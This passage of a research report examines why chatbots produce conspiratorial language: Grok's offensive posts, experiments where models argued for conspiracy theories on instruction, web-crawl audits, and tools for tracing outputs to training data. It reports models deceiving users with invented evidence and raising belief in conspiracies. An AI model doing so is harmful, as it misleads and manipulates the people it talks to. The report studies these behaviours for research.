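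xAI published no figures from these experiments, and it had an obvious interest in blaming a few sentences of instructions instead of its model. Its best evidence is that other services running on Grok models were unaffected. But those services weren't replying to threads on X, so they differed in more than their instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also points to a change in Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, which included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI did not list that line.

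Pretraining is still relevant. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, points out that language models initially train on unfiltered web text and says that the new instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. The instructions explain why the language appeared that day, but a model with different pretraining might have responded to them more mildly.

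### Arguing for a conspiracy theory on request

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested operator instructions in controlled persuasion experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. Except in the experiment on accuracy, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

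The table shows results from conversations in which the model was instructed to argue for the theory. "Obeyed" is the share of these conversations in which the model tried to, and the last column is the share of its checkable claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

| Model | Obeyed | Average change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
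| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, so they can't have been doing much to prevent this kind of argument. The accuracy instruction had a much larger effect. In some conversations the model argued against the theory it had been told to support, and even when it argued for the theory as told, it was less persuasive. When GPT-4o was told to argue against a theory, the accuracy instruction had no detectable effect on its persuasiveness.

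The researchers recruited a separate group for the accuracy experiment, and its prompt both demanded accuracy and withdrew the permission to invent evidence. The drop is large enough that the different participants probably don't explain it, but it's unclear how much each change to the prompt contributed.

The model achieved the remaining 4.6 points mostly with true statements. Costello and colleagues propose that it selected suggestive facts and left out their context. Conspiratorial framing works in much the same way, and it can persist even when a model is instructed to say only true things.

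GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, rather than for it as instructed, in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Participants believed the theory less afterward. All four newer models received the same instructions, so the difference in their behavior must come from the models or from safeguards around them.

These experiments show what a model can write when an operator asks for it, but not how often it would write that way unasked. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, but it might never introduce a conspiracy theory in ordinary use. A model that refuses to argue for one could still tell a suspicious user that they have noticed something most people miss.

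### The user's own messages

Users also shape the answer, often without meaning to. A chatbot can accept the premise of a leading question by answering it. The *Supplementary Materials for “Just Asking Questions”* gives the example "Why are chemtrails so harmful?" Leading questions made little difference in FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, but a long conversation gives the chatbot much more text that expresses suspicion to match. Similarly, Grok matched the threads on X, and other models matched a list of conspiratorial beliefs when they rated survey statements.

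Research by the Policy Genome project found that the language of a question affects how likely a chatbot's answer is to contain disinformation or propaganda (Euronews, 2026). This could be because search returns different pages in Russian than in English, or because the training text differs between languages.

### An exclusion test

A researcher who finds a conspiratorial answer can rule out these causes by changing one condition at a time. If the conspiratorial language remains after every change, it probably comes from the trained model itself. If it disappears after one of them, the cause removed by that change was necessary for the answer, although pretraining may still have contributed.

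1. Turn search off. If the language disappears, the chatbot needed something from the pages it found. The rate may also rise, because search brings in fact-checks as well as propaganda. Questions about events after the model's training data ends are little use here, since without search it can only guess.

2. Fix the instructions. Through an API, researchers can write their own operator instructions or leave them out, and can often choose a dated version of the model so that it doesn't change during the study. They can then add suspect lines back one by one, including any that ask for scepticism or engagement. The company may still apply filters that nobody outside can see.

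3. Start a fresh conversation for every question, with any memory of earlier chats turned off. NewsGuard lists conversation history among the things that change a chatbot's answers, along with location and subscription level.

4. Use neutral wording, such as "What are chemtrails?", and keep the language of the question the same. Asking the leading version separately shows how much of the effect comes from the user's framing.

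5. Take many samples. If a model gives a conspiratorial answer 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that 20 samples will contain none. With 100 samples the chance is 0.6%. One answer can mislead in the other direction too. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in *Uncensored AI*, tested a chatbot of that name that told them, "Wake up, sheep", but it sometimes gave thoughtful answers when they repeated a question. Researchers also need many different questions, since a hundred answers about chemtrails say little about anything else.

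6. Test the base model, if the developer has released it. Since a base model only continues text, the researcher should give it a neutral opening, such as the start of an interview, and give the assistant the same text. If both produce conspiratorial language at similar rates, the habit was probably there before post-training. If only the assistant does, post-training is the likelier cause, but it may have amplified something too rare to show up in the base model's samples.

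## Counting conspiratorial text in web crawls

If a base model already produces conspiratorial text, the cause is probably its pretraining data, much of which comes from web crawls. The best-known crawl is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, so it lacks much of social media.

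Developers usually train on cleaned versions of the raw archive, such as FineWeb or Dolma 3, the collection used to pretrain Olmo 3. Anyone can download these, so researchers can measure how much text of a given kind they contain. Recent audits have measured state media, extremist speech and political leaning, but cover conspiratorial writing only indirectly.

### How a crawl audit works

An auditor first chooses a corpus. The raw archive shows roughly what was on the web, a cleaned corpus shows what was left for training, and only the developer's final mixture shows what a model was trained on. Companies keep that mixture secret, so auditors of commercial chatbots have to use an open dataset as a proxy corpus.

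The auditor then labels either whole websites or individual documents and counts the tokens in each category. Tokens are a better unit than pages because a model learns from every token, so a long page affects training more than a short one.

Counting conspiratorial text both before and after cleaning is useful because filters can miss their target and remove other text. Sasha Luccioni and Joseph Viviano examined 1% of Common Crawl's files in 2021. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) recounts that such work found hate speech on 2–6% of pages, and that some of it survived ordinary filtering. Also in 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, an early cleaned version of Common Crawl that is now mostly of historical interest, and found that its filters disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

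Duplicate pages can double a count. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, but only 58 million would remain without duplicates, because the corpus still contains copies of pages that Common Crawl saved more than once. The larger number is the better guide to how often a model would be trained on this material, and the smaller one to how much distinct text there is.

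Developers also give some sources extra weight. Suppose a cleaned crawl has 900 billion tokens, of which 900 million are conspiratorial, and the developer adds 100 billion tokens of reference works that contain none. Conspiratorial text makes up 0.09% of this collection. If the model reads the crawl once and the reference works four times, it reads 1,300 billion tokens in all, and the conspiratorial share falls to 0.07%. (These figures are invented.)

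### Labelling whole websites

The simplest way to find conspiratorial text is to list the websites that publish it and count every page on them. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023), in *A Golden Age*, built such a list to study how conspiracy sites and news media link to one another. They used Google to find one or two sites for each theory, followed links to similar sites, and reviewed every candidate twice, dropping any they disagreed about. The final list had 755 websites: 227 about QAnon (the theory that Satan-worshipping paedophiles run the US government), 193 about UFOs, 134 about COVID-19, 104 about 9/11 and 97 about a flat Earth.

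Common Crawl contained no pages from 309 (41%) of these sites. They were very small, often only a few dozen pages, so the missing share of the text is probably far below 41%. A model trained on Common Crawl couldn't have learned from these sites directly, although other sites may have copied their material. Hanley and colleagues were studying links, so they didn't measure how many tokens the other 446 sites contributed or how much of that text would remain after cleaning.

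The list is reliable partly because it is narrow. It includes only sites that each centre on a single theory, and 101 of the 104 sites about 9/11 have "911" in their domain name. It leaves out 8kun, a forum used as a starting point for finding QAnon sites, because 8kun also hosts discussions of COVID-19, Ebola and UFOs. The forum would be worth including in an audit of training data, since one busy forum may hold more conspiratorial text than hundreds of tiny sites.

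Lists also go out of date. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, found that more than half of the domains on unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. The owners of one site, YourNewsWire, moved it to a new address and renamed it NewsPunch. An old list is still useful for old crawls, which preserve the pages of dead sites, but it misses sites that have moved since.

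A site can be relabelled without changing. In Li and colleagues' audit, the United States is the largest source of English-language state media pages, and 58% of the US pages come from outlets labelled as state-controlled. The labels come from the State Media Monitor database, which reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025. Under the previous year's labels, none of the US pages would have counted as state-controlled.

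A website's label is also a poor guide to any particular page. For *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) collected 29 million articles from 4,076 sites of high, mixed and low reliability. The three groups covered many of the same stories but took different stances on them, so labelling pages by topic wouldn't work either. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language training data by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses all but the official view of certain subjects. A similar filter for 9/11 would remove the official investigation along with the conspiracy theories.

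### Document classifiers and base rates

A document classifier is a program that labels each page as belonging to a category or not, so it can find conspiratorial text on any website. But because almost all pages are about something else, even a low error rate on those pages produces many false positives.

Suppose that 0.1% of pages in a corpus are conspiratorial, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. A million pages would give these results:

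| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged pages (about 8.3%) are conspiratorial. An auditor who reported the flagged share would put conspiratorial text at 1.09% of the corpus, nearly eleven times the true figure.

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

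true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%. But it is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumed a rate of 0.9%, the estimate would double to 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would be negative.

Running a second classifier on the flagged pages helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag 810 conspiratorial pages and about 100 others, so 89% of the remaining pages would be conspiratorial. In practice, two classifiers may well make the same mistakes.

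In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist speech in the original Dolma, an earlier corpus than Dolma 3. They had four language models screen a random sample of 200,000 documents, using three definitions of extremism. The number of flagged documents ranged from 195 to 1,356, depending on the model and the definition. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents, which narrowed the range to between 150 and 286.

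Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had labeled extremist and found that only ten were. Six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news reports about extremism or terrorism. Most of the remaining ten were either heated political writing or discussions that were hard to judge without local knowledge.

If a third of the documents that passed both checks are extremist, the rate in Dolma is roughly 0.03%. This figure is uncertain because the sample had only 30 documents and the researchers had no good way to estimate how many extremist documents the models had missed. Mattheis used repeating an extremist conspiracy theory as one of three signs of extremism, but the study doesn't count documents with that sign separately.

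A classifier's test results can also be misleading if the test set differs from the crawl. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, labelling 3.84% left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning. In a test on news articles, the classifier was correct for 83% of the articles it labelled left-leaning and 80% of those it labelled right-leaning. But only 39% of the test articles were neutral, whereas the classifier labelled 94% of the Dolma 3 documents neutral, so these accuracy figures don't apply to Dolma 3.

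The classifier wrongly gave a political leaning to 14% of the neutral test articles. It must have made this mistake less often on ordinary web pages, because it flagged only 6% of Dolma 3. How much less often is unclear, and with so few pages flagged, even a low error rate could mean that many of them are neutral.

### Debunking, fiction and court records

Even a perfectly accurate reader would have to decide what to count as conspiratorial. A fact-check headed "No, the water company didn't poison the reservoir" uses most of the same words as the conspiracy theory. A libel judgment may set out the claim at length before finding it false. Criminal court records can be false positives for a different reason: conspiracy is a criminal charge, and an indictment for price-fixing may describe a group that really did act in secret. A thriller may have all the traits of a conspiracy website except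 being presented as true.

Whether documents such as thrillers belong in the count depends on which explanation the researcher is testing. They are false positives in a count of text that promotes conspiracy theories. But if a chatbot can assemble conspiratorial language from ordinary storytelling, the researcher should count them too. It makes sense to tally documents separately by whether they are fiction and whether they support the theory they describe.

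Existing labels don't make it easy to distinguish conspiratorial text from fact-checks and novels. Bates and colleagues' excerpts include no examples of either genre, so a classifier trained only on them could not learn the difference.

### Crawler blocking

The contents of a crawl also change as publishers withdraw from it. A website can use a robots.txt file to list pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but studies in 2025 found that the crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

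Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. They also found that the share of FineWeb tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the part collected in 2020 to 0.26% in the part collected in 2025.

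The evidence doesn't show that blocking has made training data more conspiratorial, mainly because the paper gives no figures for how much of FineWeb comes from outlets with low ratings. FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, which has its own crawler, and the paper doesn't report how blocking of that crawler varies with a site's factual rating. Some of the fall may have happened before 2023, when few sites blocked AI crawlers. OpenAI's own data may have lost less, because publishers such as the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post have licensing agreements and allow its crawler.

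The paper's figures for "hyperpartisan" content are larger but not usable. In one place, the right-wing share of FineWeb rises from 19.3% to 24.8% and the left-wing share from 18.9% to 22.4%. Unlike the 0.46%, these can't be shares of all tokens, because together they would make up nearly half of a general web corpus. They may be shares of the text from sites with a political rating, but the paper doesn't specify this. Elsewhere, it uses a different method of rating sites and reports a combined share that rises from 27.7% to 31.0%.

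A site can be hyperpartisan without being conspiratorial. The second rating depends on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared a site's links on Twitter. Typical word pairs on the left-wing sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH" (the US National Institutes of Health), while "Jesus" often appears with "God" on the right-wing sites, so some of these sites probably belong to universities and churches.

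Li and colleagues' audit of state media shows how much the denominator matters. Outlets under state control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the last, abrupt part of this rise to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. But state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of pages over the same period. Multiplied together, these figures put state-controlled outlets at about 0.14% of all pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The newer crawl would therefore expose a model to only slightly more state-controlled news but far less public broadcasting. If conspiracy sites follow the same pattern, the loss of reliable reporting may matter more than any growth in conspiratorial text.

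Figures for English are also a poor guide to other languages. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones.

### From a count to a model's answers

A count shows what text was available to a model. If a corpus doesn't mention a conspiracy theory, the model can't have learned the theory from that corpus. But even a million pages about the theory wouldn't show that the model learned to write like them, or that the style still appears in an assistant's answers after post-training.

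Ceron and colleagues measured the stance of training documents on eight policy issues, then asked the models trained on those documents to agree or disagree with statements about the same issues. The correlation between the two was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed it before any post-training. However, the study covered only eight issues, and the corpora were so similar in stance that a model's answers would probably have matched a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own.

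*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a count with a training experiment and tests of commercial chatbots. It studies Chinese state propaganda, which aims to build trust in a government, so its results are evidence about a related behaviour and not about conspiratorial language.

They compared 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest that one had copied the other or that both had copied a third. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the corpus, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that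 mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so searching only those sites would have missed the other 88%. Official language had spread well beyond the sites that first published it. Conspiracy theories probably spread in much the same way, so counting them by domain could seriously undercount them.

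The researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on this material by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the propaganda was in their training data, but it doesn't show any effect on the views the models express.

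The training experiment addressed that question. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates
- ordinary documents from CulturaX.

Every version then received the same fine-tuning in English, and GPT-4o compared each one's answers with those of a version that had skipped the extra pretraining. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. Asked whether China was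 an autocracy, the version trained on ordinary web text answered that it was, while the version trained on scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

Because the versions differed only in their training text, this comparison is much stronger evidence of cause than a count or a correlation. But it probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model. The propaganda came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. A commercial model's corpus would be far larger, with the same articles scattered through it.

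Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. If Chinese-language propaganda had influenced the models, the Chinese answers should be more favourable to China's government. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75% of the time. For other questions, they did so 53% of the time, about what chance would produce.

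Larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern when judged by GPT-4o and Claude Opus, each of which rated some of its own answers. The pattern also held for questions from real users. The researchers also looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

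These comparisons have other possible explanations. People writing in Chinese may be more positive about China without any script, and companies may post-train their models differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single result is conclusive but argue that state influence best explains all of them together. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers replicated the phrase completion, the Chinese–English comparison and the international comparison on the newest models available at publication.

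They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. English-language conspiracy writing has plenty of stock phrases but no central author, and it is a small part of the English text in a crawl, which also includes fact-checks of the same claims. The Chinese results make it plausible that conspiratorial text in a crawl affects a chatbot's answers, but the effect would probably be weaker in English.

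## Matching output text to training documents

Corpus counts show how much conspiratorial text a model could have learned from, but not where a particular answer came from. The most direct way to look for a source is to search the training data for the answer's exact words. This works only if the data is public, so researchers have mostly done it with the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Nearly all of this work is about copied text in general. The main exception is a 2021 study of conspiracy theories in GPT-2, but the researchers couldn't search that model's training data.

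### Searching trillions of tokens

Scanning several trillion tokens for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For example, the eight-word corpus "the pump failed before the pump ran dry" gives this list:

1. before the pump ran dry
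2. dry
3. failed before the pump ran dry
4. pump failed before the pump ran dry
5. pump ran dry
6. ran dry
7. the pump failed before the pump ran dry
8. the pump ran dry

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. To count "the pump", the computer finds the first and last entries that start with it, 7 and 8. It can do this by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating, so a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps. The real index stores each entry's position in the corpus instead of its text. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took two days to build on one large machine and filled about 10 terabytes. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

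The list also works for partial matches. "The pump leaked" isn't in this corpus, but it would belong between entries 7 and 8. One of those two entries must have the longest matching opening, and both match as far as "the pump". A single lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at a given word.

### From an answer to a list of documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on this index that highlights matching passages in an Olmo model's answer and shows the training documents that contain them. It works in five steps:

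1. Split the answer into tokens and find the longest span starting at each one that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't break up a word or run past the end of a sentence or line. The tool drops spans that lie inside longer ones.
2. Discard the common spans. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens and keeps the spans with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, so a 458-token answer gets 23.
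3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula for word overlap.

BM25 scores a document by adding up a score for each query word the document contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each match counts for less in a long document because long documents contain more words of every kind. Each repetition of a word also adds less than the one before. With typical settings, a word that appears ten times counts only about twice as much as a word that appears once. OLMoTrace uses the user's question and the model's answer together as the query. Unlike an influence function, BM25 uses no information about the model, so it can't estimate how a document affected the model. It also ignores whether a document supports or refutes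 a claim.

For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. A human expert rated the relevance of an early version's results from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match), and the top-ranked documents averaged 1.90. GPT-4o rated the same documents 1.73 on average. After the researchers adjusted the settings, the average GPT-4o rating rose to 1.82, with 63% of the top documents on the right topic. These later results may be slightly high because the researchers used GPT-4o's scores to choose the settings.

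The tool has worked with Olmo 3 since November 2025. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tested it by asking the model for his biography. The model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded an AI company, and none of the documents he saw were about him. One, a page about someone else, matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

The search covers post-training examples as well as pretraining text, so it could match a conspiratorial phrase to an example answer. It can't detect whether the model was rewarded for agreeing with users, because rewards aren't text. Even a good match doesn't establish that the training text caused the output. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior researcher at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she finds the connection intuitive.

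### A rare name and a stock phrase

Suppose a chatbot without web search writes two sentences, neither of which repeats anything from the user:

- "Inspector Odile Varnham signed the false reservoir report on 14 March 1987."
- "They don't want you to know what's in the water."

(The sentences and the figures that follow are invented, and for simplicity each word is one token.)

If "Inspector" makes up one word in 100,000 of the corpus, "Odile" one in 10 million and "Varnham" one in a billion, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻²¹. The six words of "they don't want you to know" are all common. If each makes up one word in 300, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵, more than a million times higher. The filter therefore favours the three-word name over the six-word phrase.

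Suppose the search finds the name in four documents: a blog post about the reservoir, two copies of it, and a forum thread that quotes it. All four also give the date. The same name and date are unlikely to have arisen twice independently, so the model probably learned the claim from at least one of these documents. The search can't show which one, or whether the model also learned its suspicious tone there. It could have learned the claim from the blog and the tone from thrillers.

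The stock phrase might appear in 60,000 documents, of which 40% are conspiracy pages, 30% advertisements, 20% fiction or parody and 10% fact-checks. If the tool picks ten at random, the chance of getting at least one conspiracy page is 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰), so anyone looking for a conspiratorial source will almost certainly find one, even if the model learned the phrase elsewhere. The chance of getting at least one fact-check is 65%, and BM25 may rank it first if it discusses contaminated water at length.

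A researcher could instead count how often the phrase appears in each kind of document across the corpus, or look for many phrases that are rare outside one kind of source. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study of the second kind by Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University, which looked for expressions that appeared in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in infini-gram's web data. These expressions covered 41.6% of the text in bestselling self-published books with substantial signs of AI writing, and 37.2% in bestsellers with no detected AI text. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence of heavy borrowing. A search for phrases typical of conspiracy sites would need a similar comparison, perhaps with neutral answers from the same chatbot.

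### How long a match has to be

Short matches often happen by chance. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt OLMoTrace's search, because its full code isn't public, and indexed the pretraining data of Olmo 3. They collected sentences that did not occur in full in the training data of the models they tested. Parts of these sentences still matched the training data. The matching spans averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49.

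Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often OLMo 2 continued a passage exactly as the original did. It reproduced ten-token continuations about a quarter as often when the passage was outside its training data as when it was inside. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.02% for passages outside the training data and 0.74% for those inside. A ten-token match is therefore weak evidence that a model memorised a passage, while a 50-token match is strong evidence.

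Long matches are rare in ordinary use. When Barmina and colleagues gave three base models everyday sentences to continue, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a matching span of 50 tokens or more. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, 9% to 14% did. The longest matches after everyday sentences included Bible passages and reading-comprehension texts. The study didn't test assistants, but Ai2 reports that post-training largely stops models from repeating long passages and that they still reproduce shorter phrases from pretraining. A conspiratorial answer will probably match the training data only in fragments, many of them no longer than matches that occur by chance.

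The matching text may also leave out the conspiratorial framing. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of a related behaviour, used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's moral judgements. It reports little overlap with the training data, mostly in the reasoning and not in the verdict. This is evidence that the model didn't copy its verdicts, but it could still have learned them from text that expressed the same view in other words. Exact search misses paraphrases, so finding no match for a conspiracy theory doesn't show that the model invented it.

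### Conspiracy theories in GPT-2

In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) asked whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, had memorised conspiracy theories. They had no access to its training data, so they looked for indirect signs of memorisation.

The researchers began with 257 Wikipedia pages on conspiracy topics and kept the 17 topics for which at least six of ten crowdworkers had heard of a conspiracy theory. For each topic, they gave the model a neutral opening, such as "The Earth is", and collected 20 continuations. Seven crowdworkers judged whether each continuation affirmed a known theory, and the researchers checked the ones that a majority said did. This method tests whether the model asserted conspiracy theories but doesn't test for conspiratorial framing.

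The first sign was that GPT-2 generally produced more conspiracy theories at lower temperatures, especially about UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, a flat Earth, the Illuminati and the moon landing. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and lowering it makes the model choose the most probable words more often. The rate of conspiracy theories dipped slightly when the model always chose the most probable word. Levy and colleagues concluded that conspiracy theories were deeply rooted in the model.

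The second sign was that larger models affirmed conspiracy theories more often. At the default temperature, the largest model did so in nearly 10% of its continuations, the medium model in about half that share, and the smallest in just over 1%. With 340 continuations per model, the smallest model's share amounts to only about four.

Researchers prompted GPT-2 with "The conspiracy theory is that" and collected 5,000 completions at each of three temperatures. They searched Google for the completions and measured how closely the first page of results matched each one. The completions that were most predictable under GPT-2 tended to match the results best, though the relationship was much weaker at the highest temperature.

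Each of these signs could have causes other than memorisation. Sampling at a low temperature shows which text the model assigns high probability, but not whether it learned that text from one page or thousands. Larger models write more coherently, so crowdworkers may find their conspiracy theories easier to recognise. A stock phrase would be predictable and easy to find on Google, whatever its source.

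Levy and colleagues distinguished memorised theories, which match the training data exactly, from generalised ones, which express the same ideas in new words, and hallucinated ones, which follow no existing theory. They couldn't reliably separate the three, so they counted the first two together as memorised. Their results are good evidence that GPT-2 absorbed well-known conspiracy theories in pretraining, but don't identify any source. A researcher could now repeat the study on an Olmo model and look for exact matches, although distinguishing generalised theories from hallucinated ones would still take human judgement.

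### Searching on behalf of a closed model

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial chatbots, but they can search a public corpus as a proxy. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lets anyone search OLMo 2's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index for larger collections, and its public service includes a 2025 release of Common Crawl. A match shows that a phrase was on the web, where the chatbot's developer could have collected it. Finding no match is less informative, because the developer may have used other sources.

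Barmina and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Michael Aerni and others compared chatbots' answers to ordinary requests with a large snapshot of the web. Up to 15% of the chatbots' text overlapped with the snapshot, but the study counted any match of at least 50 characters. That is about nine English words, short enough to include many stock phrases.

### Membership tests

A membership test is meant to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, a researcher measures the probability the model assigns to the document's words. An unusually high probability suggests that the model was trained on them. Stock phrases are easy to predict anyway, so better tests adjust for how predictable the text is.

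Tests of whether a document was in a model's training data often do little better than chance on pretraining data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) evaluated several of these tests on Pythia, a family of open models, using copies saved when the models were over 95% of the way through one pass of their data. It compared documents the models had already been trained on with documents that came later in the pass. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a test couldn't appear to work just because, say, the unseen documents were all newer. The study measured AUC, the probability that a test scores a random training document above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. No test did significantly better than 0.5 at any model size tested, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and the study doesn't rule out that the tests work on some kinds of document.

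One reason for the failure is that a large model may be trained on a document only once among billions, which leaves little trace. Another is that copies make it harder to tell seen text from unseen text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested OLMo 2 on Wikipedia text collected after its training data ended. The passages that looked memorised were all boilerplate or copies of text that had been on Wikipedia long before. Similarly, a conspiracy article might look memorised even if the model was trained only on fact-checks that quoted it.

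Researchers are still trying to improve the tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) proposes a score that corrects for how uncertain the model's predictions are. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes newer tests that combine weak signals from many documents to judge whether a whole dataset was used in training. These tests would suit checking whether a company trained on a particular conspiracy website, which may have thousands of pages.

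*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports strong results for fine-tuning data, which is usually much smaller than pretraining data. The method focuses on words that the model failed to predict. An unusually high probability for the correct word in these cases suggests that the model was trained on the text. This could help determine whether fine-tuning examples contained conspiratorial language, but it requires the model's word probabilities and a similar model for comparison, preferably the base model, which companies rarely release for their chatbots.

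When a chatbot provides only answers, researchers can test for training data with a quiz called DE-COP. The publisher Tim O'Reilly and his colleagues used it to test whether OpenAI had trained on particular books. They showed the model a real paragraph and three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original, which a random guess would get right a quarter of the time. The same quiz could use paragraphs from a conspiracy website, although a model might recognise a widely shared paragraph even if it wasn't trained on the site.

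## Estimating which documents influenced an output

Finding a document that matches an output doesn't show how the output would have changed if the model had been trained without that document. Measuring this directly for each of billions of documents would require retraining the model each time, which is too expensive. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, are formulas that estimate the effect without retraining. Researchers have applied them to language models with billions of parameters since 2023, but their main experiments cover facts, grammar, arithmetic, refusals and toxic language, and don't test conspiratorial language.

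### How the formula works

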